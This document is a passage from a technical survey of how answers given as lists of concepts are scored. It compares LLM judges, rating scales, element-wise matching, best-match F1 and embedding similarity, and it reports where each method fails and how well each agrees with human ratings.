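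Without a reference list, a judge can check an answer only against its own knowledge, so it will approve any misconception it shares with the model. Missing concepts are a particular problem. Like the models that reviewed answer keys for Chen and colleagues, a judge may well flag an irrelevant concept but fail to flag that calculus is missing. Even an incomplete list helps if it includes calculus, because the judge can then check for it.

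It therefore makes sense to use the list to measure recall but not precision. The judge checks whether the answer covers each reference concept, and separately whether each concept in the answer is a sensible response to the question.

### Coarse and fine rating scales

A ten-point scale gives more detail than a three-point one only if the judge can tell ten levels of quality apart. ELITR-Bench, a 2024 test of language models as meeting assistants, had GPT-4 grade answers from 1 to 10. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (Perez Tapia, Liu and Xue, 2026) reports that a comparison with human scores showed only three distinct groups, 1 to 2, 3 to 5 and 6 to 10, so an answer with a 9 was not reliably better than one with a 6.

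Perez Tapia and colleagues therefore used a scale from 0 to 2 to compare three systems that answer questions about meetings. The LLM judge and the human rater agreed on the best system but ranked the other two differently. The comparison used 32 questions and a single human rater, so it is weak evidence for or against the scale.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues also suggest that judges make little use of the extra points on a finer scale. When they replaced the 9-point scale with a 99-point one, the share of pairs in which GPT-4o's most likely scores tied rose from 17 to 20 percent, and Llama's share fell only from 35 to 24 percent.

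Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had twelve graduate students and six language models score the same 150 items from six benchmarks on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which, unlike Pearson's r, falls if one group gives consistently higher scores than the other, even when both rank the items the same way. Over all the items, people and models agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale.

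This result gives only limited support for short scales. Raters could use fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the experiment tested the range of numbers rather than how many steps raters had to choose from. The 0–100 scale also did better than the 0–10 scale, so shorter wasn't always better. The best scale varied by benchmark, and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, was an exception to the overall pattern.

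The same models also scored less consistently across the three scales when rating the quality of open-ended answers than when rating more objective tasks. Scores for open-ended answers may therefore not be comparable between studies that use different scales, even after conversion to a common range.

Overall, the evidence favors a short scale with a clear description of each level. If the short scale produces too many ties, averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, can recover some of the detail.

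### Judging one item at a time

The shortest scale has two values, correct and incorrect. This is too crude for scoring a whole list. In element-wise judging, the judge applies the scale to each item, which is easier than judging the list all at once, and a program counts the results.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, use it for 9,045 factual questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items from Wikipedia tables. One question asks which films won the Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022. The reference list is *Vaselinetjie*, *Kanarie*, *Poppie Nongena* and *Gaia*. A model answered *Wonderlus*, *Gaia*, *Poppie Nongena* and *Vaselinetjie*. The scoring has four steps:

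1. A program splits both lists into items. It ignores any text outside the list.
2. It measures the word overlap of every possible pair and finds the one-to-one matching with the greatest total overlap. Here, three titles pair with themselves. *Wonderlus* has no word in common with *Kanarie*, so it stays unpaired and counts as incorrect.
3. An LLM judge sees the question and one pair at a time, and marks the model's item as correct or incorrect. It accepts all three pairs.
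4. The program computes precision, recall and F1 from the items marked correct. All three are 3/4 = 0.75.

Pairing the items first saves a lot of computation. Two lists of ten have 100 possible pairs, but the judge has to read at most ten. The judge can also correct mistakes made by word overlap. It can accept "title game" for "championship game" and reject an entry that copies the reference but gives the year as 2002 instead of 2000.

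Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran chose element-wise judging because they found that judging the whole list at once correlated poorly with human evaluation. They explain that when most items look plausible, a judge tends to accept the whole list and miss individual errors and omissions. Their detailed check against human labels compares element-wise judging with word overlap, not with whole-list judging, so it doesn't show how large the difference is between the two ways of judging.

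For that check, people graded 3,313 items from three models' answers to about 200 questions. The judge agreed with the human graders on 92.8 percent of the items. Cohen's kappa, which like Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance agreement, was 0.79. F1 scores based on the judge's verdicts had a Pearson correlation of 0.965 with those based on the human verdicts, and were slightly lower on average.

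Several things made high agreement easier to reach. The human graders followed the same criteria as the judge, and the program computed F1 from their verdicts in the same way. The agreement therefore shows that the judge applies the criteria as people would, but not that the criteria are fair to good answers missing from the list. Many answers also fail completely, and graders easily agree on those. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored zero on 39 percent of the full set of questions. Even a simple rule that accepted pairs above a certain word overlap agreed with the human graders 89.3 percent of the time, only 3.5 points less than the judge.

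Deciding whether two short facts match doesn't seem to require a large model. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran rescored one model's answers with three smaller judges. The smallest had 4 billion parameters, compared with 120 billion for the original judge. Its scores differed from the original judge's by an average of 0.022, with a Spearman correlation of 0.972. When they ran the original judge five times on three models' answers, no model's overall score varied by more than 0.0017.

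### When word overlap is good enough for pairing

Word overlap paired items almost perfectly in ListQA, even though it handles paraphrases badly. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran checked all 3,313 pairings by hand and found 3,303 correct, or 99.7 percent. They also replaced word overlap with cosine similarity between embeddings and rescored two models on all the questions. More than 90 percent of the answers kept the same score, and each model's average changed by less than 0.002.

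This is because the items are mostly names, titles, dates and numbers, which people rarely paraphrase. If the award winner is *Poppie Nongena*, a model that answers correctly will write "Poppie Nongena". When the two methods paired an item differently, the item was usually wrong under both pairings, so the verdict stayed the same.

The result may not carry over to free concepts, because they don't have fixed names. In the machine-learning example, "coding fundamentals" and "programming basics" have no words in common. If the program treats them as it treated *Wonderlus* and *Kanarie*, the pair never reaches the judge, so only two of the model's four concepts can count as correct, which limits F1 to 0.50. If the program pairs the concepts by embeddings, the judge can accept the paraphrase, and F1 can reach 0.75. The embeddings only have to find the closest counterpart, and the judge decides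 whether it is close enough.

### Calling the judge only for what rules can't match

*KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the pairing problem by showing the judge the entire reference list. The benchmark includes 1,183 questions that ask for a complete set, such as the 88 officially recognized constellations. The sets come from textbooks, official documents and similar sources, and leave out disputed topics, so the lists are close to gold answers.

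A program first standardizes capitalization, spacing and punctuation, then accepts every exact match. The LLM judge decides whether each remaining item means the same as any item on the reference list. It should accept aliases, abbreviations, translations and small spelling differences, reject items that are merely related, and answer "false" when unsure. The program then matches the accepted items one to one with reference items and computes F1 from the number of matched pairs.

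Exact match almost never accepts a wrong answer, so rechecking those items with a judge gains little. The judge can handle all the leftover items for a question in one call, whereas ListQA uses a separate call for each pair. In the machine-learning example, "linear algebra" matches automatically. The judge then receives the other three concepts with the experts' full list, where it can find "programming basics" without relying on word overlap.

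The procedure may credit a model twice for the same concept, because the judge marks each item "true" or "false" without naming the reference item it matches. If a model lists both "coding fundamentals" and "introductory Python", the judge might accept each as a match for programming basics, and the program could then match the second one with calculus. Asking the judge to name the matching item would solve this. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results may depend on which model is the judge.

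Neither procedure gives credit for good items missing from the reference list. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran acknowledge that ListQA penalizes correct items that aren't in the Wikipedia table. Their judge's instructions are also strict about additions. In one example, an answer about Tom Brady's teams names the New England Patriots with the right dates, but the judge should mark it incorrect because it adds his Super Bowl wins, which can't be checked against the reference. A judge that took this literally might reject "probability and statistics" because the experts mentioned only probability theory.

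For open lists, the judge could also assess whether each unmatched item is a sensible answer to the original question. The table shows the effect on the machine-learning example, assuming the judge accepts both paraphrases and considers data structures a sensible prerequisite.

| Procedure | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListQA, pairing by word overlap | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ListQA, pairing by embeddings | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
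| KnowledgeBerg | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| KnowledgeBerg with the second question | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The last row equals the generous reader's score because the judge also accepts data structures and counts calculus as missing. But precision now depends on which prerequisites the judge accepts, and a lenient judge would let a model raise its precision by adding plausible filler.

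## Controlled tests with known errors

In a controlled test, researchers change a good answer in one specific way and check how the score responds. Replacing "calculus" with "organic chemistry" in the experts' list of machine-learning prerequisites should lower the score, while replacing it with "differential and integral calculus" should hardly change it. Nobody has to rate the altered answers, because the researchers already know which ones are worse.

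Some tests use changes of increasing severity. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026), a language model rewrites each answer at six levels, from mildest to most severe: a paraphrase, a simplification, a missing detail, a plausible error (a nearby town instead of the right city), an obvious error, and a confident answer that is completely wrong. Without the paraphrase, a score that falls whenever the wording changes could be mistaken for one that detects errors.

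The edits being compared also have to change a comparable amount of wording. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) adds a harmless word to one copy of a sentence and "not" to another copy in the same place. Both copies differ from the original by one word, so if "not" moves the embedding further, the difference must come from the word's meaning.

### Replacing labels with near and distant ones

Chochlakis and colleagues tested best-match F1 on artificial labels, which allowed them to set the true similarities themselves. They placed 24 labels evenly around a circle, 15 degrees apart, with

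similarity = 0.5 + 0.5 × cos(angle between the labels)

For each example, a program drew one to four correct labels, usually close together. Each label then had a fixed probability of being replaced by another a set number of steps around the circle. Near substitutions were one to four steps away and far ones five to eight. Every combination of settings had 1,000 examples.

In the simplest case there is one correct label and the program always replaces it. The formula then gives these scores:

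| Distance of the wrong label | Ordinary F1 | Best-match F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0 | 0.98 |
| 4 steps | 0 | 0.75 |
| 8 steps | 0 | 0.25 |

The full experiment showed the same pattern. Ordinary F1 barely changed as the wrong labels moved further away, and in some settings it rose. Best-match F1 fell steadily as the distance and the share of replaced labels increased.

This success is partly guaranteed, because the same similarities determine how bad an error is and how much credit it gets. Chochlakis and colleagues also ran a more informative test, using similarities that were wrong. When they mixed in random noise, best-match F1 still separated near from far substitutions more clearly than ordinary F1 at moderate noise levels, but only about as well at 80 percent noise. When they shuffled the rows of the similarity table, so that labels received each other's similarities, the advantage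 disappeared.

Random noise is a fairly gentle test, since errors in both directions tend to cancel over 1,000 examples. An embedding model that places "doctor" close to "patient" will do so every time the two words come up, so its errors don't cancel in this way.

Another experiment divided the circle into a positive and a negative half, as with emotions. One simulated system identified only the correct half and always gave that half's most typical labels. A second system replaced every correct label with a nearby one. The first system scored as high as the second or higher on ordinary F1, because typical labels are sometimes exactly right. Its advantage was less consistent on best-match F1, especially when scores were averaged over examples. A language model that gives the same standard list for every question in a field would resemble the first system.

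### When concepts form separate clusters

Some groups of concepts are close in one sense but not interchangeable. To simulate this, Chochlakis and colleagues used two circles of 24 labels each and treated a label from the wrong circle as a serious error. When the similarity scores reflected the gap between the circles, best-match F1 fell as more substitutions crossed from one circle to the other.

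They then calculated the similarities as if all the labels lay in a single three-dimensional space. The circles had a radius of 1 and were 0.2 apart, one above the other, with

similarity = 1 / (1 + straight-line distance)

The next label on the same circle is 0.26 away, which gives a similarity of 0.79. The label directly across the gap is 0.20 away and gets 0.83, although it is a much worse answer. With these similarities, best-match F1 no longer changed with the share of substitutions that crossed the gap. Random noise did less harm. A half-and-half mixture of noise and the correct similarities still worked about as well as the correct similarities alone.

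An embedding model also places all terms in a single space. Neural networks are part of machine learning rather than a prerequisite for it, but texts on machine learning mention them alongside linear algebra and probability. The model may therefore place all three close together, and a list of prerequisites that wrongly includes parts of the subject would score too high.

### Repeated near-synonyms

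Best-match F1 can reward repetition even when every similarity is correct. The earlier machine-learning list had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.81. Suppose the model pads it with near-synonyms of "linear algebra", such as "matrix algebra", each with a similarity of 0.90 to "linear algebra". For simplicity, assume they are exactly as similar to the other reference concepts as "linear algebra" is.

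| Near-synonyms added | Precision | Recall | Best-match F1 | One-to-one F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.27 |

Adding a concept raises precision whenever its similarity is above the current average of 0.79. It can't lower recall, because each reference concept keeps its best match. The score therefore rises by a few points even though the answer names no new prerequisite, whereas under one-to-one matching the same padding lowers the score sharply.

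Near-synonyms in the reference list distort recall instead. If the experts had listed linear algebra and four near-synonyms of it, the model's original answer would have a recall of (3.25 + 4 × 0.90) / 8 = 0.86. Omitting calculus would count for an eighth of the score rather than a quarter.

Chochlakis and colleagues simulated a related problem, in which a system found only one of two groups of correct labels and kept adding labels from that group. Best-match F1 rose moderately, but squaring or cubing the similarities removed the increase. Squaring doesn't prevent the increase in the machine-learning example, because the squared similarity of a near-synonym is 0.81, well above the average squared precision of 0.65. Adding four near-synonyms therefore still raises F1 from 0.67 to 0.71.

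### Negation and opposites

Inaccurate similarity scores limit how accurate best-match F1 can be. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) tested the similarity scores of 29 embedding models. A program converted sentences into graphs of their meaning, changed one element and turned the graphs back into sentences. The researchers then checked whether each model rated the original as more similar to a true paraphrase or to the altered sentence. The table shows how often the altered sentence scored at least as high as the paraphrase.

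| Change | Example | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | "good" becomes "bad" | 31% |
| Negation | "need" becomes "don't need" | 29% |
| Swapped roles | the snake bites the tiger, or the tiger bites the snake | 21% |
| Missing detail | the snake bites the tiger, or the snake bites | 10% |
| Broader term | "snake" becomes "animal" | 9% |

Part of the difficulty is that a negated sentence keeps nearly all the words of the original, while a paraphrase may replace most of them. Many of the models did well on paraphrases that reused most of the original words, but the best model scored only just above 0.80 on a set with more varied wording.

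Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured the effect of word overlap by comparing nine embedding set-ups on two tasks, which gave 18 tests. When reversed instructions kept most of the original words and faithful versions didn't, every reversal scored higher than every faithful version in 13 of the tests. After Frias balanced the word overlap, the chance that a faithful version outscored a reversal ranged from 44 to 82 percent, depending on the set-up and task. Guessing would give 50 percent. The experiment used only 80 pairs of texts, so the exact figures are uncertain, but it suggests that unbalanced tests exaggerate how poorly embeddings detect negation.

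*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with similar results, compared English sentences and their altered versions with translations into more than 275 languages. Because the translations are in other languages, the altered versions usually have no advantage in shared words. Negation was easier to detect than the other three changes tested (opposites, swapped roles and broader terms).

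Real answers, however, don't come with balanced wording. Frias also audited a working filter meant to block rewrites that changed an instruction's meaning. It approved all 56 harmful rewrites because they all scored far above its cosine similarity cutoff of 0.60. One that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.96. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a sentence about research grants had a similarity of 0.98 to a version with "not" added and 0.96 to a version that differed by two words but wasn't negated.

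BERTScore has the same weakness. *MedMeta* (2026) had language models write conclusions from medical studies, some of which had been altered to state the opposite of their findings. BERTScores ranged from 0.840 to 0.845 for conclusions based on the altered studies and from 0.835 to 0.855 for those based on the correct studies.

Lists of concepts rarely contain the word "not", but they do contain pairs such as "supervised learning" and "unsupervised learning". Single words with opposite meanings can also have similar embeddings. *A New Pair of GloVes* (2025) evaluates updated versions of an older type of word embedding. The ten word pairs on which one version disagreed most with human ratings were all opposites with similar embeddings, such as "agree" and "argue". *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) found that cosine similarity was also a poor way to tell synonyms from opposites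 inside newer language models, though other tests could recover the distinction from the models' internal activations.

Accuracy also depends on the length of the text. In the study by Michail and colleagues, it was about 15 percent lower for paragraphs in which only one sentence had changed than for single sentences. Whole-list similarity is probably also less accurate when only one concept in a long list is wrong.

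### Changed numbers and names

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the right answer named an investor with 20 percent and the wrong one named an investor with 5 percent. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The rate was 56 percent for models built from large language models and 51 percent for older types.

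Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, set an easier task that required no reasoning about a condition. They took a measurement such as 2 meters and checked whether its embedding was closer to that of 2.5 meters than to that of 7 meters. Across 24 models, the order was right for 68 percent of the comparisons, and the best model reached 75 percent. In the two models they examined most closely, "2.5 kilograms" was scored as more similar to "7.5 kilograms" than to "3 kilograms", apparently because the strings look alike. Weighting some vector entries more than others barely helped, so the problem isn't just the cosine formula.

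Names that differ by one character are equally risky. BRCA1 and BRCA2 are different genes, but they had a similarity of 0.96 to 0.98 in the three biomedical models tested in *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026). All three models scored the two genes higher than "cortisol" and "stress hormone", which describe the same substance. These models give high scores to almost any pair of terms, including 0.77 to 0.93 for "cortisol" and "stock market", so a similarity of 0.9 from one of them is very weak evidence that two terms mean the same thing.

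### Broader, related and ambiguous terms

A model that answers "mathematics" when the experts wrote "calculus" is less precise but not exactly wrong. Cosine similarity can't represent this properly because it is symmetric. It gives the same score to a model that answers "calculus" when the experts wrote "mathematics", although the first answer is too broad and the second too narrow.

Broader terms caused the fewest failures in the English tests by Li and colleagues, but those tests kept only altered sentences that an automatic check flagged as contradicting the original. Most sentences altered with a broader term don't contradict the original, so the 9 percent figure may not apply to them. In the translation tests, which used a looser filter, broader terms were about as hard to detect as opposites.

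Related but wrong concepts are probably the greatest danger for a list. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) warns that "cat" and "dog" can look as similar as true synonyms. Medical terms provide a measured example in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), which compared three embedding models:

| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Renal cell carcinoma" and "RCC", its abbreviation | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
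| "Bladder" and "Head-and-neck", different parts of the body | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.77 |

In the first and third models, the wrong pair scored higher than the correct one, so no threshold could accept the abbreviation and reject the wrong body part. In the second model, the correct pair scored higher, but only by 0.02.

Technical terms with everyday meanings should cause similar trouble. "Trees" on a list of programming concepts means a data structure, and "regression" in statistics doesn't mean getting worse. Best-match scoring embeds each concept separately, without the rest of the list, which would make the meaning clear. Direct measurements of this effect are hard to find. A specialist model may not solve the problem. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model with extra medical training understood jargon less well than the general model it came from. That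 experiment tested language models rather than embedding scores, so it is only indirect evidence.

A simpler remedy is to put each concept in a short prompt before embedding it. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) found that prompts helped embedding models distinguish words with similar meanings from words that are only associated. For a list of prerequisites, the prompt could name the subject, but whether this would fix ambiguous terms remains to be tested.

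### Why the same models do well on benchmarks

Embedding models with these weaknesses can still match or beat people on standard benchmarks. In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2026) had people do the same tasks as 13 embedding models, such as sorting texts into groups, ranking documents by relevance and rating the similarity of sentences. Averaged over 26 combinations of task and language, the best model scored 80.1 and people came fourth with 77.6.

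These scores measure agreement with each benchmark's existing labels, which may be arbitrary. When sorting scientific papers by topic, people scored 49.2 and the best model 84.6, but many of the papers fit several fields, and the annotators agreed with each other no more than chance would predict. The model was better at reproducing the benchmark's categories, which doesn't mean it understood the papers better. In a controlled test, by contrast, the researcher knows that replacing "withhold" with "administer" is an error.

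The best model also beat people at ranking documents, 96.4 to 87.2, even though the annotators agreed fairly well on that task, so poor labels don't explain every success. Ranking documents depends mostly on recognizing the right topic, which embeddings do well, but that doesn't help detect a changed number, because the topic stays the same. People scored much higher than the best model at rating the similarity of Arabic texts, 67.5 to 40.9.

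The human scores are rough. Each task had only 20 to 50 items, and at most two people did each one. All were male co-authors of the study, aged 20 to 35, with experience in language processing.

### Planting errors for LLM judges

The same method works for LLM judges, but the changes have to target different weaknesses. To test whether order affects a judge's choice, a researcher shows it two answers, then swaps them and asks again. Suppose that over 100 pairs the judge picks the same answer both times in 70, whichever comes first in 25 and whichever comes second in 5. Then its choice depends on order in 30 percent of pairs, and in most of those it favors the answer shown first. Zheng and colleagues found this kind of position bias in the judges they tested in 2023.

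Testing for length bias requires an answer that is longer but no better. Zheng and colleagues made one by rewording the items of a list and adding the reworded copies to the original. When used as judges, GPT-3.5 usually preferred the padded list, while GPT-4 rarely did. Both models are long out of date, but the test is still useful because near-synonyms cause a similar problem in best-match F1, so researchers can compare LLM judges and best-match F1 on the same padded lists.

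Testing whether a judge favors its own style is harder, because it may score its own answers above another model's when they are in fact better. In a fairer test, the judge's model rewrites the other model's list without adding or removing concepts. After a person confirms that the content is unchanged, the judge scores both versions, and any gain must come from the wording.

To test how a judge handles plausible but wrong items, the researcher can add "number theory" to one copy of the machine-learning list and "medieval history" to another. A judge that rejects only "medieval history" is checking whether an item sounds right rather than whether a student needs it. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) describes similar edits for longer texts, such as adding a negation, swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name with another from the same document. *Can We Trust the Judges?*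 (2026) tested automatic measures of accuracy on answers with progressively worse factual errors. Some measures tracked the decline well, while others were less sensitive to subtle errors.

The researcher should also remove a good item from some lists, because judges may overlook omissions, as the models did in the answer-key experiment by Chen and colleagues.

Planting the errors also avoids relying on human labels, which can be wrong. *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval* (Benescu and de Jong, 2026) examined cases where a reasoning model accepted a document that human annotators had marked irrelevant. In most of these cases, the annotators had interpreted relevance too narrowly, so the standard labels would have counted the model's correct judgments as errors.

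### How often the errors occur in real answers

A controlled test measures how often a metric misses an error that the researcher has planted. The effect on real scores also depends on how often models make that error. Suppose a metric misses 30 percent of negations but only 10 percent of related but wrong concepts. If one concept in 1,000 contains a negation and one in ten is related but wrong, then in 1,000 concepts the metric misses, on average, 0.3 negations and 10 related but wrong concepts. It misses over thirty times as many related but wrong concepts as negations because they are so much more common.

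The frequencies in this example are invented, and tests with planted errors can't measure the real ones. To measure those, people have to check a random sample of answers from the models and questions the metric will be used on. Failure rates may also differ in that sample, because most of the negation tests used full sentences, while a list of prerequisites consists of phrases two or three words long.

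## Correlation with human similarity ratings

Comparing a metric's scores with human ratings of real answers shows how well the metric works on the mix of good and bad answers that models actually give. The results vary a lot, partly because raters judge how similar two texts are in some studies and how good an answer is in others.

### Rating phrases against a reference list

Wu and colleagues ran the closest test to scoring a list of concepts, using keyphrases. They collected the phrases that five systems, ranging from an older method that needs no training data to GPT-3.5, produced for 50 computer science papers and 50 news articles, each with a reference list. Three crowdworkers rated how close each system phrase was in meaning to its nearest reference phrase, then how close each reference phrase was to its nearest system phrase. This gave 13,401 phrase ratings. Agreement between the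 raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.75, which supports tentative conclusions by the customary thresholds.

The table shows Kendall's τ between these ratings and the scores that each method gave to single phrases.

| Method | Computer science papers | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.590 | 0.684 |
| SpanBERT embeddings | 0.562 | 0.653 |
| FastText embeddings | 0.635 | 0.693 |
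| Phrase-BERT embeddings | 0.631 | 0.755 |
| SimCSE embeddings (unsupervised version) | 0.677 | 0.762 |
| General sentence embeddings | 0.705 | 0.780 |
| The same model, tuned on keyphrases | 0.735 | 0.794 |

Whether embeddings help depends on the model. SpanBERT did worse than exact match, and FastText, an older type of word embedding, was hardly better on the news articles. SpanBERT learned to fill in missing stretches of text, which does not push phrases with similar meanings toward similar vectors, whereas the general sentence model's training does. Wu and colleagues then tuned the general model on 1.04 million keyphrases, some from the same two collections as the test documents. The tuning added 0.03 and 0.01, so the general model already had most of the advantage over exact match.

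SpanBERT looks better on the other coefficients. Its Pearson correlation on the computer science papers was 0.757, against 0.705 for exact match. Exact match scores each phrase either 0 or 1, which produces many ties, and the coefficients treat ties differently.

Wu and colleagues also scored whole lists and compared the results with F1 scores calculated from the human ratings. Best-match F1 with the tuned embeddings beat the other metrics by more than 0.15 in Kendall's τ. Substring matching did slightly better than exact match, but two more elaborate alternatives did worse: a precision measure that allows partial matches, and a score that combines word matches, spelling similarity and a penalty for duplicates. BERTScore on the joined lists came second on the news articles but did poorly on the computer science papers.

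These results are good evidence that a suitable embedding model can replace a person who compares two phrases. They are weaker evidence for the score as a whole, because the raters followed the same procedure as best-match F1. In the machine-learning example, a rater and the metric would both score "data structures" low because nothing on the experts' list is very close to it. They would agree even though the concept is a good answer. The study also can't settle the dispute over one-to-one matching, since the human F1 scores used the best-match rule too.

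### Longer texts

Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues (2026), in *SEFORA*, ran a similar test on comments about student essays. They split each comment into units that make a single point. "This is well-written, but try to make it more concise" contains two. Two graduate students then rated 120 pairs of units from 0 (unrelated or contradictory) to 4 (nearly equivalent), and the researchers correlated several scoring methods with the average of the two ratings:

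| Method | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|
| Word overlap | below 0.1 |
| Embeddings | at most about 0.67 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.81 |

An LLM judge isn't automatically better than embeddings, as GPT-5 nano's result shows. The two best judges look better than people, because the students' ratings correlated at only 0.76 with each other. But the judges had an easier target. The average of two people's ratings contains less noise than one person's ratings. A third rater as reliable as the first two should correlate with that average at about

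0.76 / √((1 + 0.76) / 2) = 0.81

The best judges were therefore about as good as one more person.

The embeddings may have done worse here than on keyphrases because both comments in a pair were about the same paragraph of the same essay. The comments therefore nearly always shared a topic, which is what embeddings recognize best. The raters also gave contradictory comments a 0, and embeddings are poor at detecting opposites.

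For whole essays or legal opinions, embedding similarity can correlate less with human grades than word overlap does. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German, compares several metrics with the average human grades for 45 written solutions. Three word-overlap measures, including ROUGE, correlated with the grades at 0.68 to 0.72, while sentence-embedding similarity correlated at only 0.32. With 45 solutions, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, roughly 0.5 to 0.8 for word overlap and 0.0 to 0.6 for embeddings, but they hardly overlap.

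The graders used a rubric based on the reference solution, so solutions that followed the reference closely should have earned better grades. Length explains only part of the correlation with word overlap. MoverScore, an embedding measure that compares texts word by word, was an exception to the weak results, so the weak results may come from compressing a long legal argument into a single vector. If so, that is another reason to embed the concepts on a list separately.

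### Why a correlation of 0.97 says little about single answers

The highest correlation in this literature comes from a comparison of whole models. In *SEMSCORE*, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) used answers from 12 language models to 252 instructions, ranging from coding problems to ideas for blog posts. Human experts had written a target response to each instruction. SemScore is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a model's whole answer and the target response. People graded the answers from A to D, with one expert doing most of the new grading for the study. Aynetdinov and Akbik then averaged each model's grades and metric scores, and correlated the averages.

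| Metric | Kendall's τ | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| SemScore | 0.879 | 0.970 |
| BERTScore | 0.848 | 0.944 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 Instruct | 0.840 | 0.911 |
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 0.788 | 0.933 |
| BLEU (word overlap) | 0.667 | 0.865 |

G-Eval with GPT-4 reached a τ of 0.855, but only on 11 models, because the researchers left out GPT-4's own answers. Its ranking differed most from the human ranking on Alpaca, an early open model that people ranked seventh of the 12 and G-Eval ranked last.

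The differences in τ reflect only a few pairs of models. Of the 66 pairs among the twelve models, SemScore put 62 in the same order as people did, BERTScore 61 and ROUGE-L 59, so SemScore led BERTScore by one pair.

ROUGE-L's correlation of 0.933 suggests that these correlations measure how well a metric ranks models rather than how well it scores individual answers. When asked for an example of what people say when someone arrives safely, one model answered "Thank goodness you arrived without any issues." The target response was "Glad you made it safe and sound." The human grade was an A, but the ROUGE-L score was only 0.143. A metric can often make mistakes like this and still rank the models well, because most of the errors average out over 252 answers.

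A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that the human scores for one model's answers have a standard deviation of 1, and that the 12 models' average scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. A metric gives each answer its human score plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2. Within one model's answers, the correlation with people is

1 / √(1² + 2²) = 0.45

Averaging over 252 answers shrinks the noise to 2 / √252 = 0.13, so the correlation between the models' averages is

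0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.13²) = 0.97

A metric with an item-level correlation of 0.45 could thus match SemScore's system-level result. SemScore's actual item-level correlation may be higher or lower. The calculation also assumes independent errors, and averaging won't remove the error if a metric consistently favors one model's style.

It also helped that the 12 models ranged widely, from GPT-4 down to two base models not trained to follow instructions. Most reasonable metrics will detect gaps this large. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) offers an even clearer example. The researchers gave language models hidden topics through extra training, then compared ways of identifying them. An LLM judge rated each guess from 1 to 5 for its similarity to the true topic. With one of the models, their new method averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 for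 simply asking the model and 1.38 for guessing from its answers to 20 unrelated questions. A different scorer would probably still rank the new method first.

The judge's scores for single answers are easier to dispute. In a second task, the methods had to recover a news headline. One true headline reported that officials had diverted library funds to road repairs, which delayed literacy projects. The judge gave 3 out of 5 to a guess that officials had delayed the road repairs, although the guess named the wrong project as delayed.

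### Correlations from too few models or questions

System-level correlations can also be low by accident. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* (2026) compares GPT-4o's marking with human marking on open questions from Japan's national school tests. Across the models tested, the GPT-4o and human scores correlated at 0.90 in science, 0.60 in mathematics and about 0 in Japanese. Japanese had only four open questions, compared with ten each in science and mathematics. The models also got only about a quarter of the Japanese answers right, which left little room for their scores to differ. Without the open-weight models, the correlation for Japanese fell to −0.60.

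*How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) has a similar problem. It correlates human and LLM ratings of only five models. The highest correlations were 0.63 and 0.67, and neither was statistically significant. With five models, even two rankings that differed only by one swapped pair of neighbors would miss the usual 5 percent threshold. The reported values were also the highest of many correlations between different human and automatic criteria, so chance probably raised them.

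*What Comes Next?* (2026) compares BERTScore with the average score from three LLM judges across 32 set-ups for continuing a story, but it has no human ratings. The two measures had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 and a Pearson correlation of 0.54. On a ten-point scale, the BERTScores fell between 8.0 and 9.1, while the judges' scores ran from 3.3 to 9.4. Without human ratings, the comparison can't show whether the judges' wider range reflects real differences between the set-ups. The judges' scores also covered how well the story continued, which a comparison with a reference text doesn't measure.

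### Single answers marked right or wrong

*DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025), also titled *CLEV*, provides the item-level comparison that SemScore lacks. Three graduate students marked answers to factual questions as correct or incorrect, and their majority verdict served as the standard. The students agreed almost perfectly on most of the question sets.

The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for identifying correct answers and incorrect answers. A scorer that accepts every answer can't get more than 0.5. The judge is Llama 3.1 70B, and each figure is an average over answers from four models.

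| Question set | Exact match | BERTScore | Judge with reference | Judge without reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
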